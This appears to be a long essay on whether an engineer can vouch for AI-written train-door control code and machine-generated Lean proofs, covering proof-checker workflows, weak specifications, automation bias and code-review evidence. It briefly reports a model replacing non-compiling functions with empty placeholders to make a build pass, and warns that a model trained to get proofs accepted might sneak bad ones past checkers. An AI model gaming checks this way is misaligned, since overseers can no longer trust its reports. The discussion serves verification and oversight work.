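An AI model can explain any part of the controller to the engineer in seconds, as often as she likes. If she asks about the five-second rule, it might answer that the sensor sometimes drops out for a moment and that the rule prevents false alarms. It isn't obvious that she would then understand the rule.

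Her question might mean two things. She might be asking what led the model to write the rule. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* calls an agent's explanation of itself a "post-hoc mirage" and would rely only on records that the surrounding software made at the time. This seems too sweeping, since some of these explanations may be correct, but she has no good way to tell which ones.

More often, she wants to know what the rule does and whether it is safe, so it doesn't matter much what led the model to write it. She can open the file and check whether the code keeps the old reading for five seconds. She can ask the sensor's manufacturer whether short dropouts happen, and unplug the sensor on a test rig. If the explanation passes these checks, she has learned something about the controller as a student learns from a textbook, and it would be odd to say she doesn't understand it just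 because a machine taught her.

An explanation that she has only read is worth much less. On Hardwig's account, she may rely on someone else's word if she has good reason to think they have done the necessary inquiry. A fluent answer is weak evidence of that, because a model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. She will also get explanations only of things she thought to ask about. If she never asks what happens when a sensor stops sending data, she could question the model for a week and still mistakenly believe she understood the controller thoroughly.

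A practical test is to close the chat window and have the signer predict something the model hasn't told her. For example, a colleague could ask what happens if the sensor freezes at 3 km/h as the train pulls into a station. If she understands the rule, she can work out that the release will stay off for at least five seconds, even after the train stops, and that passengers will have to wait. The colleague can then check her answer on the rig. She should pass a few tests like this before she signs, because a licensing board may question her years later, when the model is no longer available.

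### What each view requires for the train door

The moderate view, which requires ten hours of reading, is the most convincing of the four. It requires a level of understanding that a person can reach, and it gives a signer who fears blame something useful to do. The critics of scapegoating add an important condition that she must not be held responsible for more than she had a fair chance to understand.

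| | What the controller does | Why the code achieves it | When it would fail | How people and tools checked it | Could one person have this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She must be able to redo the work | Yes | Yes, for all 20,000 lines, and perhaps for the proof | Yes, since she would have to design for it | Not strictly | For the code, a few specialists could; for the proof as well, almost nobody |
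| She must know the specification, the evidence and its limits | Yes | Only for the 600 or so lines that can affect the door release | Yes, for the known hazards and the cases that the specification leaves open | Yes, including the assumptions | Yes, with some weeks of work and full access |
| She is accountable whatever she understands | No | No | No | No | She needs none, but the threat makes her more careful only if she can acquire some |
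| She is a scapegoat if she lacks understanding and control | Enough to judge whether to sign | Enough to cover any fault in the code for which she may be blamed | Enough to foresee the failures for which she may be blamed | Enough to know whether she should refuse | Yes, if she answers only for what she could have found; no, if she answers for everything |

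## Checking a machine-written proof before signing for it

A signer who only has to know the specification, the evidence and its limits can leave the 150,000 lines of proof unread if a proof checker has accepted them and she has checked several other things.

A model can write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that AI companies used for several of their best-known proofs in 2026. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which only checks finished proofs. Authors usually find the steps with *tactics*, programs that search for them. If a bug in a tactic produces a false step, the kernel rejects that step, so nobody has to trust the tactic or the model that used it.

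The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's version is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

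An author would soon notice a false statement, because nobody can prove one. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the mistake makes it easier to prove.

### The order of the checks

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to fool the checker. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. That sounds harsh, but a model that developers trained to get proofs accepted might find a way to get a bad one accepted. The signer, or a Lean specialist working for her, should therefore use the strictest checks available:

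1. Write the theorem in a separate file, called the challenge file, before looking at the proof. For the door controller, the theorem is that the code meets the 300-line specification.
2. Read every definition that the theorem uses, and the definitions behind those, down to a library that human experts have reviewed. In Lean this is usually Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics.
3. Compile everything from source with `lake build` on an isolated machine, because unreviewed code could delete files or tamper with the later checks.
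4. Add the line `#print axioms door_safe` after the theorem, using the theorem's real name. The output should list nothing except `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are Lean's three standard axioms.
5. Run `lean4checker --fresh` on the module that contains the theorem, to send the stored proofs through the kernel again. Some newer setups call this tool `leanchecker`.
6. Run `comparator` on the challenge file and the company's proof. It builds the proof in a closed-off part of the computer, confirms that the proved theorem matches the challenge file, and replays the proof through the kernel. Set `enable_nanoda` to `true` so that nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, examines the proof too.
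7. Record the version of every tool, and look up the known bugs in each.
8. List what the result assumes about the compiler, the processor, the sensors and the wiring, and find out who has checked each assumption.

In step 4, the name `sorryAx` means that the proof has a gap, because authors write `sorry` where a step is still missing. `Lean.trustCompiler`, or a name containing `native_decide`, means that the proof relies on the result of running compiled code. That adds the compiler to the trusted base, and neither `lean4checker` nor `comparator` can check such a proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bogus proof that this step exposes, because `#print axioms` lists a fourth axiom, which is of this kind.

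Any other name is an assumption that somebody added. If the list for the door controller included `wheels_never_slide`, the signer would know to ask about it. But an author can instead write the assumption into the theorem as a condition ("if the wheels never slide, then ..."), and `#print axioms` doesn't list conditions. The signer has to find those by reading the theorem.

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny presents seven tiny Lean files that all compile, including five that appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5 and one that appears to prove 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the tricks, and replaying the proof exposes a third. The remaining three rely on misleading definitions and get past every automatic check, including nanoda, so someone has to read the definitions to catch them. Sonny is a pseudonym and the files are toys, but anyone can rerun them.

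The kernel can have bugs too. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes an account of one from July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The proof contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a fault in the kernel. Lean (2026) fixed the fault in version 4.32.2 and warned that it could also defeat `comparator`. nanoda didn't have the same fault, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the fault in Lean and a different one in nanoda.

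A second checker therefore helps a great deal but does not guarantee that the proof is correct. Lean (2026) lists four kernels, three of them independent of the original, and anyone can submit another through the Lean project's site. A signer who relied on a check from before the July fix should have the proof checked again with current versions.

Moving a proof to a newer version of its proof checker can take a lot of work. According to an assessment that Anthropic's model Claude wrote for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, moving that proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of its 29,511 proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. A metro operator that may keep a door controller for thirty years should keep the old tools so that it can repeat the original check, and should budget for repairing the proof if a bug forces it to move to new ones.

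The theorem is also about the source code, not the machine code that the train runs. For programs written in Lean, *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists several additions to the trusted base, including Lean's compiler, which translates the program into C, and the C compiler that produces the executable. Engineers would more likely write a door controller in C from the start. The proof would then depend on a formal description of what C programs do, and a small mismatch between that description and the program's actual behavior can matter.

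Suppose the controller stores the speed in tenths of a millimetre per second, as a 16-bit number that can hold values up to 65,535. At 23.6 km/h the true value reaches 65,536 and the stored number wraps around to zero. If the formal description treats the speed as a whole number with no upper limit, the proof succeeds even though the controller reads zero on a moving train. Tests of the compiled program on the real processor can catch this, as well as faults that no proof about software covers, such as a relay that sticks and keeps the doors released after the software has switched the signal off.

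### A sorting program that returns nothing

A sorting program shows how a weak specification gets through all of this. Suppose a company wants to sort lists of numbers, and specifies that for every input list *x*, the output list *y* must be in order:

*y*₁ ≤ *y*₂ ≤ … ≤ *yₙ*

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is very short, uses no suspicious axioms, and passes both kernels' checks.

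The obvious repairs don't work. If the company also requires the output to be as long as the input, the program can turn [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. If it requires both lists to contain the same values as well, the program can still turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2, 2]. The company has to require that every value *a* occurs equally often in both lists:

count(*a*, *y*) = count(*a*, *x*)

A sorting function must put the numbers in order, and its output must be a rearrangement of its input. Together, these requirements leave exactly one correct output for each list of numbers. In Lean, one way to write them for a function `f` and an input list `x` is `(f x).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f x).Perm x`.

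Experts make the same kind of mistake. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. It required the result to have no duplicates and to satisfy this:

*x* is in the result ⇒ *x* is in *a* and in *b*

Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", although an empty result always satisfies it. Replacing the one-way arrow ⇒ with ⇔ fixes this, because every common element must then also appear in the result. An automated method found the fault, and across the whole set of specifications it also found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the reviewers had missed.

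The method needs only some inputs whose correct outputs are known. The specification should accept the correct output and reject wrong ones. For the input [3, 1, 2], a signer could try four wrong outputs: [], [1, 2], [0, 0, 0] and [3, 1, 2]. The ordering rule rejects only the last, a score of 25%, while the repaired specification rejects all four. She can do this before anybody writes code. The score's usefulness depends on her choice of wrong outputs, though, and Lahiri says they should resemble the mistakes people and models really make.

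### Repairing the train-door theorem

The train-door specification could fail the same way as the sorting one. A controller that never releases the doors satisfies every rule about keeping them closed, but it would trap passengers in a fire. So the specification also needs a rule that the controller must release the doors when the driver presses the button in a stopped train.

The sliding train is a harder problem. As before, *v* is the train's true speed and *m* is the speed measured at the wheel. The company has proved:

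*m* > 0 ⇒ the release is off

When a wheel locks on an icy rail, *m* is zero and the theorem doesn't restrict the release. A definition can hide this from a reader. The specification "moving ⇒ the release is off" looks correct until the reader finds an earlier line that defines "moving" as *m* > 0.

Making the controller keep the doors closed for as long as a real stop would take would not be enough, because ice weakens the braking as well. A train moving at 10 metres per second takes 8 seconds to stop under full braking at 1.25 metres per second per second. If it slides and slows by only 0.5 metres per second each second, it is still moving at 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h, after those 8 seconds.

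A better repair adds a sensor that doesn't depend on the wheels, such as a radar pointed at the track. Let *r* be the speed it measures. The company changes the specification and has the model revise the code and prove this:

(*m* > 0 or *r* > 0) ⇒ the release is off

Engineers who know the sensors then have to justify an assumption about the real train:

*v* > 0 ⇒ (*m* > 0 or *r* > 0)

The two statements together give what passengers need:

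*v* > 0 ⇒ the release is off

The assumption can still fail, because snow might cover the radar on the same day that the wheels slide. The specification should therefore also keep the release off whenever either sensor has no valid reading. The new assumption is still much safer than the original one, which a single locked wheel could break. The signer can also ask the sensor engineers specifically whether both sensors can read zero while the train is moving.

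The company should write the assumption into the theorem, where she can see it, but the theorem's conditions must not contradict each other. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls a statement "vacuous" if nothing can satisfy its conditions, because anything then follows from them. For example, the theorem might assume that the latest speed reading is always less than 50 milliseconds old and that the sensor sends a reading only once every 100 milliseconds. No train can meet both conditions, so the model could prove that the doors stay closed, or that they stay open. To rule this out, the signer can ask for a second proof that an ordinary trip between two stations satisfies all the conditions.

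### How accurately people judge specifications

These faults are easy to see once someone has pointed them out. Experiments suggest that people are bad at finding them unaided.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can check rules written in signal temporal logic (STL). STL is a notation for rules about how quantities change over time, such as "the release stays off for two seconds after the speed was last above zero". Sixty-two people, some of whom already knew formal methods, read sets of STL rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid and judged whether the rules would keep the robot out of harm and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while random guessing would average 50%.

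The participants tended to approve what they read, so they judged valid specifications more accurately than invalid ones. For a signer, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one. The participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and people who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley and colleagues (2024) tested whether better teaching would improve accuracy. Some participants learned through active exercises, some also got feedback on them, and others had neither. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups didn't differ significantly.

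If a door specification contains three separate faults and the signer has a 65% chance of spotting each one, she would find all three only about 27% of the time.

These experiments used robot games, and a railway engineer with weeks to study a familiar system might do much better. But Lahiri's expert reviewers also missed faults in specifications for simple programs. A signer shouldn't count five hours of careful reading as strong evidence that the specification is right.

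Concrete examples seem easier to judge than general rules. Lahiri reports a study of TiCoder, a system that shows a developer sample inputs and outputs and asks whether each output is right. For a program that finds the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A developer who answers "no" has decided that the result shouldn't contain duplicates. Fifteen professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time with the system, compared with 40% without it. The study supports the idea, but it was small and measured judgements of code rather than of formal specifications, so it doesn't prove that the approach would work for a train door.

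The signer can use the technique anyway. A colleague could turn the door specification into a few dozen situations, such as "the wheel sensor reads zero, the radar reads 4 metres per second, and the driver presses the button". The signer then writes down what the release should do in each one before anybody shows her what the specification requires. TiCoder picks cases where different versions of the program give different results, and the company could likewise include any situation that fresh runs of the model handle differently.

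### What people vouched for in the proofs of 2026

In 2026, mathematicians and physicists had to decide whether to accept proofs that were far too long to read. No lives depended on their decisions, but their task was much the same as the signer's, and they vouched for quite different things.

The closest parallel is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts examined it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

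The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, which is the same kind of mistake as in the sorting example. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The members therefore vouched for the meaning of the result and relied on the computer to check the individual steps. They also reported that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a problem that no proof checker would have detected. When they released the rest of OpenAI's material, they marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew of, so that nobody would mistake the release for an endorsement.

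Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was easier to accept because the theorem fits on one line. People wrote that line, and Claude wrote the other 13 million or so in eleven days. A person reading one line a minute would need more than a hundred working years to read them.

According to Anthropic, the team recompiled all the theorems from source, then built them as a single project. The build would have failed if the proof had used any `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three. The team also ran `comparator` and nanoda. The build derives Mathlib's statement of the theorem from Anthropic's, so an odd definition inside the proof could not have weakened the result.

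Buzzard, who checked the proof from outside Anthropic, ran out of memory on his own computer. He writes on Xena that he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it. He then said, in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, that the proof relies on "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". Buzzard and Anthropic vouched for the statement and the check, but nobody did so for the proof as readable mathematics, and according to the project's documentation no one has refereed it in that sense.

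The weak point in the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is the statement. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. They also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proofs. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues vouch that the kernel checked every logical step.

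But the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly in a library that AI generated. These include definitions of the 26 groups that fit into no larger family. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

His reasoning makes sense for a complete list. If a bad definition had left out one of the exceptional groups, that group would be a counterexample and nobody could have proved the theorem. The argument protects less against a definition so loose that it lets in groups that don't belong. It hardly helps the door signer, since she mainly worries about a specification that is too weak, and weaker specifications are easier to prove.

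She should also check that the formal proof covers the claim in the company's report. OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard counts around 38 cases in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. People can also disagree about whether the formal and informal claims match. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports such a dispute over OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids.

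Khanna, Putterman and Song took a more traditional kind of responsibility for their November paper on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. They solved a problem that had been open for decades by giving a method that uses no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas, and so vouched for the argument itself, as mathematicians normally do, although they hadn't thought of it. Other researchers already cite the result, for example in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026).

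The door signer can't do that for 150,000 lines of proof, but she may be able to do it for the about 600 lines of code that can affect the door release. She could have the team simplify those lines until a person can explain in two or three pages why they keep the release off, and then check that explanation herself. If the team can't make them that simple, she has a good reason to ask for a different design.

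## Judging whether a human review is real

A signer who says she has read the 600 lines that can affect the door release is believable, because that takes her about ten hours. If she said three days after delivery that she had read all 20,000 lines, a colleague could prove her wrong, because at the same rate that would take about 330 hours and three days have only 72.

One line a minute suits difficult code that she has to understand completely. Reviewers of ordinary code go faster. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied programmers who reviewed their own work during a training course. Reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective, though even then the programmers found only a little over half of the defects in their code. The table also gives a more generous pace of 300 lines an hour. Its last row covers Bun, a real program that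 an AI model translated into another programming language in May 2026.

| | Lines | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Hours at 300 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-door code | 20,000 | 100 | 67 |
| Train-door proof | 150,000 | 750 | 500 |
| Bun before its translation | 535,496 | 2,677 | 1,785 |

Few people review code full time. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson. The developers reported spending a median of about three hours a week on review. At 300 lines an hour, someone reviewing for three hours a week would need 22 weeks to review the door controller's code alone. Almost half (47%) expected to spend more time on review in five years, but even with twice the time, that code would take 11 weeks.

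### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, which Anthropic has owned since December 2025, is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. At their peak, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

If Sumner had read 300 lines an hour for all 264 hours of the eleven days, he would have read about 79,000 lines, or 15% of the original program's length. The new version is longer, so his share of it would have been smaller. He says he read a lot of the code with the Zig and Rust versions side by side and relied on other checks for the rest.

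The main one was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. People had written it in a third language, so it worked on the new version without changes. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that Claude hadn't skipped any.

At least two other Claude sessions also reviewed each change. They saw only the code change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. When Sumner noticed a recurring problem, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He once asked Claude to get all the parts to compile, and it replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. He then told the reviewing sessions to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

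The translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, Claude had set a limit on stored filenames far too low, and large projects ran into it. Claude had also left a comment saying that the number was a placeholder, which a person reading that line would probably have noticed. In another, a line looked almost identical in Zig and Rust, but Rust removes that kind of line from the version that users receive, and this one contained a step that the program needed. A careful reader could easily have approved it, but a test of the released version could have caught it.

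Nineteen is small for a program of this size, but Sumner published the count less than two months after the merge, and users may find more. The reviewing sessions also caught serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. So a model can find faults in its own work if it reviews that work in a new session, though it may repeat some of its mistakes.

A safety assessor can't copy this method for a new door controller. Bun's translation had to behave like the old program, so nearly every question about its behavior had a right answer, and people had spent years writing tests for Bun. The door controller has no predecessor, and its tests cover only the situations somebody has thought of. Sumner could also merge the code and let users try it before release, but a metro operator can't rely on passengers to find the faults.

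### Whether accountability makes people check

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did monitoring tasks in a simulated flight and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were.

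The aid stayed silent on six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Many followed the aid even though they guessed that it was right only about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%.

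The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. But they did much worse in the few cases where the machine was wrong, which are the cases a safety signer is there to catch. A company that measured only average performance would miss this and conclude that the aid had made its staff more reliable.

Accountability seemed to help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found fewer of these errors among students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated battle, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable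 aid made more mistakes, unless they were held accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and perhaps conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments.

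The most likely reason for the difference is that students in a laboratory have nothing at stake until an experimenter says they will have to explain themselves, while pilots have their licences, careers and lives to think about before the experiment starts. Safety assessors are more like the pilots. Another signature block may change little for an assessor who already takes the job seriously, and it is unclear whether it would change much for one who doesn't.

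Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation. In his own experiment, 40 people played a game with a computer partner, and half of them expected an interview afterwards. Expecting an interview changed how many resources people shared and their scores, but the game was about cooperation, not finding errors. He also points out that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. The experiments are short, whereas an assessor may work on a controller for months before she signs.

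A newer experiment with doctors is closer to a sign-off. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 licensed physicians ten written cases each. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw one from ChatGPT with its reasons, and could then change their minds. There were four groups of 24:

| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
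|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| They were fully responsible | 59.6% |
| They and the AI's developers were equally responsible | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility appeared whenever they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility, which a professional signature imposes, made practically no difference. The result for equal responsibility could be due to chance, but the improvement in the last group probably isn't. However, the groups were small, the cases came from an exam question bank, and no patient could be harmed.

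The reminders worked when a physician's diagnosis conflicted with the AI's, which she could notice only because she had committed to her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. If both were wrong in the same way, she went straight to the next case. An assessor who starts by reading the model's code and explanation has no answer of her own that could conflict with the model's, which is one more reason for her to write down her own answers first.

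Accountability can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of decisions in companies, found that accountable people were more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were right. A signer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she has checked the work. Better evidence on AI may come from *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a trial that runs until December 2027 and varies who is held accountable for an AI tool's errors. Its task is forecasting product demand, so its results will be weak evidence about assessors.

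### When the AI looks like a colleague

What a company calls its AI can affect how carefully people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,261 managers in finance and human resources five documents with planted errors. The managers read that an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee had produced the documents, which were otherwise the same.

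On average the label made no clear difference. But 23% of the managers worked at organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. In this group, managers caught 16% fewer errors when the label said "AI employee" instead of "AI tool". They also assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) gives the drop as 18%. Effects that appear in only one subgroup often fail to replicate, so a company shouldn't rely much on the exact number.

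The 16% drop was 7 percentage points, which implies that managers in this group caught only about 44% of the planted errors even when they thought a tool had made them. The documents were of a kind they dealt with in their own jobs.

The managers in this group who saw the "AI employee" label also asked for an additional review 44% more often. In a company with several layers of approval, a request that looks cautious can also mean that each reviewer is counting on the next one. The last person to sign then relies on earlier reviewers who each expected someone else to read the code.

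### What signatures did for auditors and lawyers

Since 2009, the partner who leads the audit of a British company has had to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature*, found that several measures of audit quality improved after the change and that audits became more expensive. Both findings are consistent with partners doing more work once their names were on the reports.

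The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 2017, audit firms have had to name the lead partner in a public form, but the partner doesn't sign the report personally. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found little sign that this improved audits. Perhaps a signature affects people more than an entry in a database does. Part of the British improvement may also have had other causes, since the rule took effect during a financial crisis, when auditors had many reasons to be careful.

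The British result is the best evidence that a personal signature can improve professional work. But audit partners could respond to having to sign by doing more of what they already knew how to do. They understood the accounts, could send their teams back for more evidence, and could charge for the extra hours. A railway assessor with the same freedom might respond in the same way, but one who has two days and no access to the people who ran the model can't.

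A signature doesn't always mean that the signer has checked the work, as court cases have shown. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury suit against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz did the legal research with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. He wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. Courts have since sanctioned many other lawyers for similar filings.

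LoDuca was in much the same position as someone who signs off on a program that another person got from a model. He signed even though he had a clear legal duty to check, checking would have taken him minutes, and his opponent was certain to look up the cases. A safety assessor's check takes weeks, and usually nobody is trying to prove her wrong.

These cases show that a professional duty and the threat of punishment don't reliably get lawyers to do even a check that takes very little effort. They can't show how often lawyers sign without checking, because nobody counts the filings with real citations or the ones with fake citations that no one noticed.

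### How well people find faults in a machine's work

In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), 17 of 21 people who programmed with AI help submitted code containing both security weaknesses that the researchers had planted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they liked AI.

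Effort is a particular problem for the door signer. She is finished if she approves the controller, but if she objects, she has to explain the fault, persuade the company, wait for a new version and check that too, possibly with 6,000 rewritten lines in it. A company can reduce this difference by including time for a second review in the original schedule.

Most of this research may make professionals look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that fitted their normal work. Many of the other nine used people recruited online, who had no particular reason to try hard and judged things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

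An experienced railway assessor who examines a door controller has expertise and a reason to care, so she probably does better than a student in a simulator. But her expertise has to match the task. If she is an expert on doors but a beginner at reading proofs, the studies of beginners apply to her when she reads the proofs. The doctors and pilots were also experts, and simply telling them they were accountable didn't improve their results.

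Explanations from the AI don't necessarily help reviewers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The human-AI teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

People may also fail to learn the skills they need for checking. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to do better than those who let it write everything.

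The trial measured how well people learned something new in about an hour, not whether experienced people lose what they know. Its results are therefore less worrying for today's assessors, who learned to program before they had AI, than for the people who will replace them. If a railway wants assessors in 2045 who can find a five-second rule in the code, it may have to let some juniors write and debug controllers by hand, even though a model would be quicker.

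### What happens to agents' code on GitHub

People in experiments are being watched, so they may review differently than they do in their everyday work. GitHub records show everyday reviews, but they come almost entirely from software that can't hurt anyone.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at the history of public projects that use coding agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. This suggests that developers at first trusted the new tools too much and then learned to check them.

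The same records can support a gloomier conclusion. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had told the agent to make it, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues say that agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author.

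The person who instructed the model helped to produce the code. A railway company that counted her as the independent check on safety work would be breaking its own rules on roles, so it should leave her approval out of any statistics on independent review.

Projects also merged agents' changes several times faster than people's and discussed them less. Reviewers might have paid less attention, but the changes might also have been simpler, or the developer might have checked them before opening the pull request. Another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to an agent. A project can therefore review a larger share of its changes while examining each one less closely.

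*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tried to measure attention more directly by counting human reviewers' comments per thousand lines in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, the rate had dropped to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for changes without signs of AI use, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps reviewers had less time for everything, or automatic tools had already caught the mistakes that people used to comment on.

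It also measured the share of changes that got at least one formal review from someone other than the author. The share was about 80% for changes without AI and typically 8 percentage points lower for those with it. For "fleet operators", developers who run many agents at once, it fell below 30%. This group matters most for predicting the future of review, because companies that want the full benefit of AI will want their engineers to work this way.

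Developers say much the same about themselves. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, which quoted the practitioner who no longer reads much code, also reports a 2026 survey that found agents much more involved than the year before, although people still considered themselves accountable. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said that passing tests and plausible explanations were not enough to accept an AI's change. They wanted a clearer link between the code, a person who had verified it and the people who would maintain it.

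Surveys are useful, but they record what people think they should do, which often differs from what they do. Neither surveys nor GitHub records cover assessors who prepare formal reports for railways, but both show the habits of the developers who will supply the code and the first round of review. If those habits get worse, assessors have to find more of the faults themselves.

### Signs of an empty review

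A company, a regulator or a court may want to know whether a particular review was real. They can't observe what the reviewer was thinking, but they can examine the traces she left.

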